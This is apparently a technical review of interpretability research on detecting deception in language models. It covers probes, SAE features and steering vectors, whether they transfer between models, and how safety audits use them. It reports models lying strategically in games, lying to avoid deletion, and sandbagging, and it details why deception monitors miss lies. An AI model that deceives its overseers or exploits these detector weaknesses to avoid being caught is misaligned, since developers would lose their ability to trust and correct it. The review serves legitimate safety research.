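The most direct published attempt to transfer a deception finding between models moved a probe across three model families. The probe scored well, though prompt length may account for part of the score. Other studies show that deception probes often fail on a different kind of deception even in the model they came from, so it is unclear what feature there is to transfer.

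### What counts as deception

A model deceives when it asserts something that it internally represents as false. Whether the statement really is false doesn't matter, as these cases show:

| Case | Statement is false | Model represents it as false | Model presents it as true | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the wrong capital and names it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A character lies in a story the user asked for | Yes | Yes | No | No |
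| The model accurately summarises a report about fraud | No | No | Yes | No |
| The model knows the capital and names another to mislead the user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model has learned the wrong capital and, trying to mislead, names the right one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A feature labelled "deception" might respond to errors, fiction or text about lying. It might also respond to something that often accompanies a lie, such as an instruction to lie or a secret to keep. The definition leaves out misleading by omission, which needs its own labels.

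It is hard to establish what a model represents as false. Researchers usually ask the model each question plainly first and keep only the facts it gets right. This is reasonable for capital cities but much less so for a model's plans or motives. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds seem insufficient alone. A transfer needs such examples for each model, because model B may not know the facts that model A lied about.

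The evidence is better for one part of the definition, the model's representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes trained to separate true from false statements on one dataset also work on others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording explains this, using classifiers given only the words. These classifiers scored close to chance on most of the datasets and transferred substantially less well than the published probes.

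The truth signal matches less well between model families. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scored attention heads for how strongly they track whether a statement is true to the supplied context. For Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, scores computed for one model with the other's probe weights had a correlation of only 0.10 with scores from the model's own weights. A Procrustes rotation raised the correlation to 0.31, still lower than within a family. Even a perfect truth probe would not identify lies by itself, because a model can also represent a statement as false while reading or quoting it.

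### Labelled features during a strategic lie

The easiest way to find a deception feature is to search a public feature dictionary for the word "deception". In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features found this way activate when a model lies to win a game.

The game is adapted from Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. The prompt casts the model as the Fascist Leader and gives it an invented history of five rounds. In the sixth, other players ask the model directly which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models in the study lied at least once, but the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. The prompt also tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the results don't show that models lie without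 encouragement. Bluffing in a game is arguably closer to role-play than to deceiving a real user.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at features with deception-related labels in a Gemma Scope dictionary. Features for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the selected features fired reliably, and its label concerns secrecy. This is less surprising given how dictionaries get their labels, since there is no particular reason to expect a feature that fires on news stories about misinformation to fire when the model misstates its own role.

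The team also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features related to deception, dishonesty, identity and concealment. Turning the deception features fully down or fully up did not stop the model from lying about its side. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for at least one simple topic. There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text.
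- Maximising a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising a feature for people falling for trickery made the model lie where it otherwise had not.

DeLeeuw and colleagues describe these steering results through examples and give no success rates. They acknowledge that lying may be so entangled with playing the game that suppressing a feature could not remove one without the other. A simpler explanation is that Llama's labelled features may be as inactive during lies as Gemma's, in which case suppressing them would remove almost nothing.

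Unlabelled features seemed to do better in a second experiment, in which Llama could trade on inside information. Across 149 prompts, feature activations separated responses in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. But the features that differed most describe trading (quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and trading code), and the researchers had grouped the responses by whether the model traded, not by whether it lied.

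Gemma's "deception and betrayal" feature was inactive during most of the lies, so even a perfect match for it in Llama would not transfer any finding about lying.

### Keeping a secret

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) had more success steering a narrower behaviour. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so researchers can trace how one feature contributes to another in a later layer. The study used public transcoders for Qwen3-4B and 100 prompts, each containing a random string, an instruction to keep it hidden, and then a user's request for it.

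Starting from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", the researchers traced connected features through to the output. They kept those whose steering switched the model between revealing and withholding the string, which left 112. If a feature's activation is $x$, they steered it to

$$x' = x \pm 5x$$

so positive steering multiplied it by 6 and negative steering by −4.

Negative steering on the ten most common features made the model reveal the string on every prompt where it had withheld it. Positive steering was much less reliable. It made the model withhold the string in 21 percent of the cases where the model had revealed it, but it also made the model reveal the string in half of the cases where the model had withheld it. Negative steering on just two of the ten features, one for secrets and one for obscuring information, worked as well as steering on all ten. Other pairs from the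 ten made the model reveal the string in 45.8 percent of cases on average.

This is good evidence that the features affect whether Qwen reveals a secret, but weak evidence about lying, because Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information on instruction. An open refusal such as "I can't share that" counts as deceptive in their test, although it asserts nothing false. They also found and tested the features on prompts of the same kind, and all the controls came from the same list of 112 features.

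The secrecy feature that fired in Gemma may respond to secrets in general, whether someone lies about them, refuses to discuss them or confesses them. Such a feature might well transfer to model B, but its label there should be "secrecy" unless it also separates lies from open refusals.

### A deception probe across three families

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies instead of using labelled features. The three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and SmolLM2-1.7B, come from different families. Each model gave an honest answer and a lie for each of 24 facts from geography, science and history. To get the lies, Nyoma told the model that it was in a story where the true answer was wrong and that it should stay in character.

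Nyoma took activations from about two-thirds of the way through each model and converted each one to a relative representation, which is a list of its similarities to 48 neutral anchor prompts. Nyoma then standardised the lists within each model and trained a logistic regression probe on one model's lists. The probe was tested on models from other families without retraining. Its AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 over the six pairings, with a mean of 0.933.

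Chance doesn't explain these scores. With 24 examples of each class, a useless probe's AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. But the six pairings reuse the same facts and prompts, so any flaw in the design would affect all of them. The most obvious flaw is that the honest prompts were short direct questions while the lies came from a fiction game, so a probe that only detected fiction would also score well.

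To address this, Nyoma added a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. A probe trained on the role-play lies then had to detect the bluffs, and vice versa:

| What changes between training and test | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Model family | 0.933 |
| Way of eliciting the lie | 0.873 |
| Both | 0.821 |

The wording of one template can't easily explain an AUC of 0.821 after changing both the model and the kind of lie. Changing the kind of lie lowered the AUC more than changing the model did. However, both formats instruct the model to say something false, so the probe could have learned to detect that instruction. Prompts where the model received the instruction but answered truthfully would have tested this.

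### What happens when prompts have the same length

Nyoma's lie prompts were also longer than the honest ones. As a control, he added neutral filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90 in the two directions. In the pairings with Phi-3, transfer failed or inverted. From Qwen to Phi-3, for example, the AUC fell from 0.96 to near zero.

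An AUC near zero is stranger than one near 0.5, because it means the probe ranked almost every padded honest answer as more deceptive than almost every lie. The probe may have partly learned to detect a long preamble, which the filler then supplied, or filler may disturb Phi-3 in some unusual way. Padding increased the distance between Phi-3's honest and lying examples to 0.35, compared with about 0.10 in the other two models. Nyoma does not determine which explanation is correct, but suggests a control that uses only the answer's tokens.

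Until someone runs that control, the length-matched evidence for transfer between model families comes from one pair of models with fewer than two billion parameters each. All the lies were ones the models had been instructed to tell, and the work has a single author. The result is promising, but it is too little evidence to support a deception monitor.

The same study found a stronger result across languages. On facts about capital cities, a probe trained on English lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.0, even at matched lengths. This shows that the signal doesn't depend on English words. The result isn't evidence about other models, and an instruction to lie could produce the same result in all five languages.

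### A signal that needs no matching

Nyoma also proposes a measure that anyone can compute in any model without aligning it to another. Take a layer's activations as a matrix with one row per token, and let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$ be its singular values, which describe how much the activations vary along each of their main axes. The residual rank is the share left over after the first eight:

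$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

Rotating the activations doesn't change this number, so the measure avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates. The idea is that a model that represents the truth but outputs something else holds conflicting information, which makes its activations harder to compress.

Nyoma fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 small to separate lying from error. The first copy was trained to answer correctly unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. The second was trained to always give wrong answers, and had not learned the right ones. Residual rank averaged 0.165 when the first copy lied, 0.076 when it was honest, and 0.077 for the second copy.

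The comparison is clever, but on short questions, differences in prompt length could account for some of the gap between lying and error. Only the lying prompts contained the trigger, which added a few tokens, and residual rank depends on length. It is always zero for prompts of eight tokens or fewer. If all the singular values were equal, it would be 0.33 for a 12-token prompt and 0.50 for a 16-token prompt.

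Nyoma controlled for length in Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts. The average residual rank of the honest prompts rose from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies. But repeating a token adds little variety, so it probably raises the rank less than ordinary text of the same length would.

A cutoff score would not carry over either, because honest answers in Qwen2.5-7B and hallucinated ones in Phi-3 both averaged 0.198. In an unpaired comparison on the smallest Qwen model, hallucinations scored higher than honest answers (0.208 against 0.176), so a high score may just reflect a hard question.

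### Detecting a lie and causing one

Nyoma also tried steering Qwen2.5-1.5B with the average difference between the model's own lying and honest activations. Nyoma added this difference to make the model lie and subtracted it to make the model tell the truth.

Adding the direction made the model give nonsense answers, such as "Harmony" in place of Mercury. These answers at first looked like successes on all eight test facts because they no longer contained the correct word. When Nyoma required a specific and plausible false answer, none of the eight passed at any layer or strength. Moderate steering made the model say it was unsure. Subtracting the direction from runs in which the model lied did not restore the truth in any of eight cases.

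Zero successes out of eight is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31 percent, so there could be an occasional effect but not a dependable one. Nyoma never steered one model family with a direction from another, so we don't know whether a deception direction has the same effect across families.

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, got a different result with a larger model, QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They count a response as strategic deception only if the reasoning acknowledges the truth and justifies departing from it to reach a goal, which makes lies much easier to distinguish from errors. When the prompt said that the model would be deleted if it revealed the truth, it lied at least 60 percent of the time on every set of facts.

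The steering vector is the main axis of the differences between activations with and without the threat. Adding it across layers 39 to 55 raised the rate of lying on prompts without the threat from 0 to 40 percent, and 8 percent of responses broke the required format.

Several differences could explain why this worked and Nyoma's attempt did not. QwQ is about twenty times larger than Nyoma's model, and the vector went into 17 layers. QwQ answered yes or no, so it could lie by giving the opposite word, whereas Nyoma's model had to invent a believable alternative. The QwQ prompts also gave the model a choice between lying and being honest. In one published example, the steered model reasoned that the user wanted it to lie. The vector may therefore have made the model read an ambiguous prompt as a request to lie, which is not quite the same as making it deceptive.

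The same caution applies to the vector's 89 percent accuracy as a detector. The tests compared prompts containing the threat with prompts that only offered a choice, so the vector could have scored well by detecting the threat.

Carrying a direction into another model adds a further risk, because mapped activations can closely resemble that model's own without having the same effect. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, mapped activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M on questions needing several steps of reasoning. After normalisation, the mapped activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. Yet adding them at low strength did not improve its answers, and substituting them for its own activations consistently made the answers worse. The task did not involve deception, and response-language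 and sycophancy vectors have transferred successfully, but a deception direction would still need its own steering test in B.

### Different kinds of deception in one model

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tests whether a probe for one kind of deception detects another in the same model. It uses four sizes of Gemma 3 and three datasets of 2,000 examples each. The first contains factual questions with an instruction to answer honestly or falsely. The second contains role-play that requires a character to deceive. The third comes from the MASK benchmark, where an answer is deceptive if it contradicts the model's separately estimated belief.

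Tested on the kind of deception it was trained on, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.98. Across kinds, the results were much worse:

| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Role-play | Instructed false answers | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Instructed false answers | MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
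| Instructed false answers | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| MASK | Instructed false answers | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

The role-play probe gets much worse on MASK as the model grows. At 27B its AUC is 0.222, so it usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its sign would give 0.778, but you would need labelled MASK examples to know to do that.

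The overall trend with model size is less clear. The six transfers average between 0.53 and 0.58 in the three smaller models and 0.42 in the largest. Kumar's separate layer analysis gives higher averages for what should be the same transfers, 0.711 at 12B and 0.602 at 27B, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain. In that analysis, retraining the probes at the best layer for the new dataset did not help overall.

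Between 29 and 41 percent of the supposed lies may not be lies, because the model gave the right answer despite being told to lie. The probe detected these answers about as well as the real lies. At 4B, its AUC was 0.999 for the right answers and 0.998 for the real lies, and at 27B it was 0.998 and 1.000. The probe therefore seems to detect that the model has been told to lie. Kumar notes that the signal might still be an intention to deceive, which would be useful to monitor, but the experiment doesn't separate that intention from the instruction to lie.

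*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a few SAE features that are strongly active under one kind of instruction, truthful or deceptive, and nearly inactive under the other. The paper calls them "deception-associated features". It selected them because they differed most between the two instructions, so they may simply represent the instruction rather than deception.

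Kumar also concludes that deception is not a single direction, since a probe limited to one dimension scored only 0.61 to 0.80. But that dimension was the axis along which the activations vary most, which may have little to do with deception. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The transfer results are, however, evidence against one direction that works for every kind of deception.

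Writing style also affects the probe for instructed lies, whose average AUC fell to 0.485 when the 27B model was asked to write like a pirate, a child or a robot, among other styles. Training the probe on four of the styles raised its AUC to 0.983 on four others. Kumar attributes the recovery to more varied training data, but the retrained probe also used layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921, so most of the improvement came with the change of layer.

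*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6 percent of the variance in their performance, more than the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens. The best single probe improved AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger gain depends on choosing probes after seeing their results, but in tests on synthetic data, probes aimed at a known type of deception also often beat the baseline.

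How well a probe generalises can also depend on the model family. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained lie detectors on MASK and applied them to another dataset, DolusChat. The detectors generalised reasonably well in Llama models, but in Qwen models a threshold that caught 90 percent of the lies also flagged more than 30 percent of the truthful responses. A team that had checked generalisation only in Llama would have overestimated how well the detectors generalise in Qwen.

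Mapping activations to another model does not correct a probe's errors in the source model. If a map from Gemma 3 27B reproduced the role-play probe's scores perfectly in another model, the carried probe would rank lies in MASK examples as badly as the original did. When a feature doesn't generalise within its source model, researchers can carry over only separate findings about role-play, instructed falsehoods or whatever else the training examples contained, rather than a single finding about deception. Each finding needs its own name and a separate test in B.

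### Keeping only the directions that generalise

A probe may fail on new kinds of deception because it mixes a general signal of deception with details of its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to separate the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on role-play and tested them on three other kinds of deception: the model conceals insider trading in a report, it is asked to confirm whether it traded on inside information, or it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

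They first found the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the axes along which those activations vary most, and then trained probes on a few components at a time. One version used labelled examples of the new kind of deception to search for the best components, but still fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. Usually, only 8 to 15 components were needed.

Another version used no data from the new kinds. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the top rating in both runs.

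| Test | Probe on all activations | 19 components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions recovered 78 percent of the possible gain for the trading report but only 25 percent for sandbagging. The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on the confirmation task, which left little room to compare the methods.

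The results partly answer Kumar's by showing that a role-play probe can fail even though the role-play data contain directions that work on other kinds of deception. The components that generalised were not the ones that mattered most to the ordinary probe, so inspecting that probe's largest weights would not have found them. But the evidence comes from one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether changing the selected components alters the model's behaviour.

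Switching to SAE features is a less promising fix. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE features with ordinary activations in Gemma-2-27B, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE features scored slightly lower or about the same in most settings. The main exception was deception combined with pressure to cause harm, where SAE features improved some of the probes.

Selecting components could make transfer between models easier, since the activation map would need to preserve only a few directions already known to generalise in A. Selecting components and then mapping them is untested. A fair test in B would need lies, truthful answers given despite an instruction to lie, honest mistakes and open refusals, in prompts of similar length and style. A transferred probe that scores the lies above the other three kinds of response would be much better evidence of a deception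 feature than a high AUC on lies and honest answers alone.

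## Relying on matched features in safety claims

How reliable a matched feature must be depends on its use and on what happens if the match is wrong. A match that is far too unreliable to show that a model is safe can still save an auditor a lot of time.

### What each use requires

The table orders four uses of matched features by how much evidence each needs, in terms of the four claims about a match: same firing, same behaviour, same effect and same threshold.

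| Use | What has to carry over to model B | If the match is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting where to look | Same firing, at least roughly | A researcher loses some time |
| Choosing prompts or answers to audit | Same behaviour, at least better than chance | The audit finds fewer problems than it could |
| Monitoring a deployed model | Same behaviour and same threshold | The monitor misses cases or swamps reviewers with false alarms |
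| Claiming that B lacks a behaviour | Same behaviour, in every form the behaviour can take, and same threshold | A harmful model passes as safe |

None of these uses depends on same effect.

A researcher who only wants a starting point can tolerate a poor match, because they will next test the candidate feature on model B's own answers, and a bad candidate will fail that test.

A weak match can also help to choose what to audit. Suppose B has written 100,000 answers, 1 percent of them show some unwanted behaviour, and reviewers have time to read 500. A random sample would contain about 5 bad answers. The 500 answers that score highest on a carried-over detector with an AUC of 0.658 would contain about 22, if the scores of good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width. MATCHA reached that AUC when carrying hallucination probes from smaller models to larger ones. The detector would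 be a terrible alarm, since about 478 of its 500 flags would be wrong, but reviewers would find about four times as many problems as in a random sample. The actual gain depends on the highest scores, which may not follow a bell curve. Reviewers should also read some randomly chosen answers, because the detector will keep selecting the kinds of problem it detects best.

A monitor needs more, including a threshold set on B, since most flags will be false when the behaviour is rare.

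Claiming that B lacks a behaviour is the most demanding use of matched features because the claim covers cases nobody has tested. A feature that detects B's lies about geography when B is told to lie may not detect B concealing its mistakes from users. Kumar found that a probe for one kind of deception often fails on another kind in the same model.

### When a matched feature stays inactive

Suppose the matched deception feature never fires while auditors test B. There are at least three possible explanations:

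- B did not deceive anyone during the test.
- The match is wrong, and the feature tracks something else in B.
- B does deceive, through a mechanism that doesn't involve this feature.

A matched feature may stay inactive because the behavior is absent or because the feature fails to detect it. Only the first is reassuring, and inactivity alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Gemma's "deception and betrayal" feature stayed inactive during most of the lies in the Secret Hitler experiment. Probes transferred to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance on questions about common misconceptions, although a probe trained on that model found a strong signal.

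How much an inactive feature should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to fire. Take some invented numbers. Auditors think there is a 50 percent chance that B deceives users in a certain setting. If it does, the feature has a 60 percent chance of firing during the test, and if it doesn't, the feature never fires. After a test with no firings, the chance that B deceives users is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.29$$

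If the feature had a 95 percent chance of firing, the same result would lower the figure to about 5 percent.

To estimate that chance, the auditors can deliberately make B show the behaviour. They might instruct B to lie about facts it knows, or fine-tune a copy of B to behave badly, as Wu and Che did with their hidden objectives. If the feature stays inactive on these examples too, its inactivity in the main test is not evidence that B lacks the behaviour. A native probe trained on the same examples then shows whether B's activations contain a signal that the feature misses. These checks cover only the kinds of behaviour the auditors thought to produce.

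### What 1,000 prompts without a firing can show

If a feature fires on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that it fires on none of $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper limit on the firing rate at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.3 percent, so a model that answers a million similar prompts a day could still activate the feature up to 3,000 times.

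The limit applies to the feature's firing rate and not to the behaviour. Suppose the feature fires on a share $s$ of B's deceptive answers, and B deceives on a share $q$ of prompts. The feature then fires on at least $sq$ of them, so $q$ can be no higher than $p_{\max}/s$:

| Share of B's deceptive answers on which the feature fires | Upper limit on B's rate of deception |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.35% |
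| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 0% | No limit |

Measuring $s$ requires labelled deceptive answers from B, and a small set gives an uncertain estimate. Even if the feature fires on all of 20 lies, the same reasoning gives a lower limit on $s$ of $0.05^{1/20}$, or about 86 percent.

The prompts also have to be independent and typical of the use the claim covers. If auditors write 10 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, they may have closer to 10 independent tests than 1,000. With 10 tests and no firings, the upper limit on the firing rate is 26 percent.

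Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar negative result, based on transcripts rather than activations. To look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in its tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had another Claude model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts and a researcher review the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. If the transcripts were independent, explicit sandbagging that the grader would notice occurred in at most about 0.3 percent of the tests. Anthropic also checked whether scores had fallen during training, but still concluded that subtle sandbagging the model never mentions "could easily go undetected". A safety claim based on an inactive feature needs the same kind of caveat.

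### One wrong label in many audits

Teams that share a dictionary or carry over features from the same source model also share the feature labels. Suppose 20 teams each audit a different model, and any label for a deception feature has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If each team finds and labels its own feature independently, an average of two audits will be wrong, and the chance that all 20 are wrong is negligible. If every team uses the same label, the average is still two, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 20 audits are wrong.

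Sharing a label also removes a way of noticing that it is wrong. A team with its own bad label might see that its results differ from everyone else's. When all 20 teams use the same bad label, their results agree, which looks like confirmation. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about using language models to evaluate other models. The evaluators in that system card came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

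A feature's description can be wrong even when the dictionary is good. Ognev and colleagues found that automatic labels are often poor, so this is a realistic risk. It is separate from the problem with a reference panel, where a fault shared by every model in the panel looks normal.

Shared labels need much more thorough checking than a single audit could justify, which is practical because the effort is spread across many audits. Wu and Che treat every automatic label as a hypothesis and test it with new examples, pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, and interventions on the feature. Each audit should also record which version of the label it used, so that if someone corrects the label, others know which audits to repeat.

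### Changes after training

Features matched between two open-weight models may no longer match after one of the models is fine-tuned. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already hosted about a million models in 2024.

Early evidence was mostly encouraging. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on base models and applied them to the chat versions. The chat versions of Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model predicted text almost equally well whether their activations were reconstructed by the base SAE or by one trained on the chat model. Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual.

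The SAEs also failed on tokens with extremely large activations, which Kissane and colleagues excluded from most of their tests. These make up less than 1 percent of tokens, and in the chat version of Mistral-7B nearly all of them were newlines or the marker that opens a text. Safety researchers often read activations at the last token of the chat template, which in some models is a newline. Training the SAE on a further 5 million tokens repaired it, compared with 800 million tokens to train one from scratch.

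*Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024) extended the test to models fine-tuned for a specific task. It applied public SAEs for the base models to a Gemma-2b fine-tuned on Python code and a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the base model and the second is for the fine-tuned model.

| Measure | Gemma-2b | Mistral-7B |
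|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Variance explained by the SAE | 0.97 → −10.27 | 0.68 → 0.58 |
| Prediction loss added by the reconstruction | 0.51 → 4.21 | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activations in the two models | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Features that never fire | 48.1% → 0.1% | 0.76% → 0.64% |

Mistral's features barely changed. In Gemma, an explained variance of −10.27 means that the squared error was about 11 times as large as if the SAE had always predicted the average activation. Almost 8,000 of the SAE's 16,384 features never fired in the base model but did fire in the fine-tuned one. In a sample of 100, they fired only weakly, but an auditor who counted every activation would have had thousands of meaningless findings. About 10 percent of Gemma's ordinary features still correlated above 0.8 with their earlier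 activations, though the researchers were unsure whether this was more than noise.

Gemma's collapse probably came mainly from a mismatch between its base and chat versions, not from fine-tuning on Python. The fine-tuned model was built on the chat version, whereas the SAE was trained on the base version, and Kissane and colleagues had already found that SAEs for this model don't transfer between the two. All of the tests used the SAEs' original training text, so they don't show how well the SAEs work on the code or mathematics problems for which the models were fine-tuned.

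### Good reconstruction can hide a changed feature

In newer models, SAEs transfer better on average from base to chat versions. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent, so most of the loss comes from the change of text rather than from fine-tuning. The Qwen models lost almost nothing, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in their original training data.

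These averages don't show a change that matters more for safety. The researchers ran the base and chat models on the same web text, and the two models' activations differed noticeably on about 13 to 17 percent of tokens. On these tokens, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE allows 100 active features per token, so the models shared only about 18 to 67 of them. Some difference is inevitable on tokens chosen because the activations differ. Still, the SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well using a different set of its features. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire instead of creating new ones.

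They then looked at refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For the base model and the chat model separately, they listed the 64 features whose activation rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists, so using the base model's list for the chat model would have missed 59 of the chat model's 64. These misses would not have been matching errors, because both lists use the same dictionary and feature numbers.

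The researchers combined each list into a single direction that approximates the chat model's refusal direction, then steered the chat model with it:

| Source of the 64 features | Safe responses to harmful prompts after removing the direction | Refusals of harmless prompts after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | About 70% | Under 5% |

Without steering, the safe-response rate was 100 percent. The chat model's features clearly influence refusal, while the base model's features influence it much less. However, the steering experiments cover one behaviour in one small model. The base model also received its prompts without a chat template, so part of the difference between the lists may come from the prompt format.

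Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests worked almost as well on chat models as on the base models where he trained them, which seems to contradict this. But his probes used the whole activation vector and only had to recognise a harmful prompt, which a base model can already do. A ranking of individual features changes more easily, and the model learns to refuse requests in later training. A finding about a behaviour that fine-tuning creates or removes is therefore the least safe to transfer from a base model to its chat version.

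### When to check a match again

A team should recheck a match whenever B's weights change, even after light fine-tuning. It should also recheck the match when the chat template or system prompt changes, when people start using B in a new language or for a new kind of task, and when anyone replaces the dictionary, the activation map or the label.

As a quick first check, the team can run the old and new versions on the same ordinary text, compare their activations, and measure how well the SAE still reconstructs them. If reconstruction is as poor as it was for Gemma-2b, that is enough to discard the match until someone repairs the SAE. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the match still holds, since Gemma-2-2B's harm-related features changed almost completely while reconstruction stayed good. The team still has to rerun the feature on labelled examples of the new version's own behaviour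 and reset the threshold on harmless prompts. If the team has saved a set of test questions, most of the work is grading the new answers.

### The case for reuse

Carrying findings across can still be useful despite all this checking, because the alternative is often a rushed audit or none. Wu and Che point out that current interpretability tools start from scratch with every release, which reusing an atlas partly avoids. Time is short even at the best-resourced companies. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, complains that Anthropic now releases models a month or two apart and gives outside testers only days.

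A screen that takes an afternoon can help testers make better use of the days they spend testing. It might show that the matched secrecy feature is unusually active in conversations about refunds, so the testers can concentrate there. If the match is wrong, they lose a few hours.

A team short of time might skip the stronger tests because the screen found nothing. Teams can prevent this by using carried-over features only to add tests to an audit, never to remove them. A wrong match can then waste effort, but it can't by itself cause a harmful model to pass.

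### How Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6

A developer with full access to its own model has less need to transfer features from another. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and subtracted the activations to get a vector. They reused the method and some of the prompts from earlier research on a different model, but computed the vector from Opus 4.6's own activations.

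The researchers then suppressed four such vectors, one at a time, while the model went through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. As controls, they also suppressed vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing one of the four made the model mention less often that it was being tested and moderately increased its misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests. Suppressing the other three or the controls had much smaller effects.

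They also checked whether the suppression had worked, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. By this measure, unspoken awareness of being tested fell substantially but remained fairly common. Without that check, readers might have assumed that the experiment showed how the model behaves when it is unaware of being tested.

Another part of the audit used natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method trains two modified copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model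 represented the user as a native Russian speaker.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions against other evidence, because they sometimes contain false details. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one prompt, the model still replied in Russian. The descriptions also led them to faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. This explains the behaviour much better than an active feature labelled "Russian" would.

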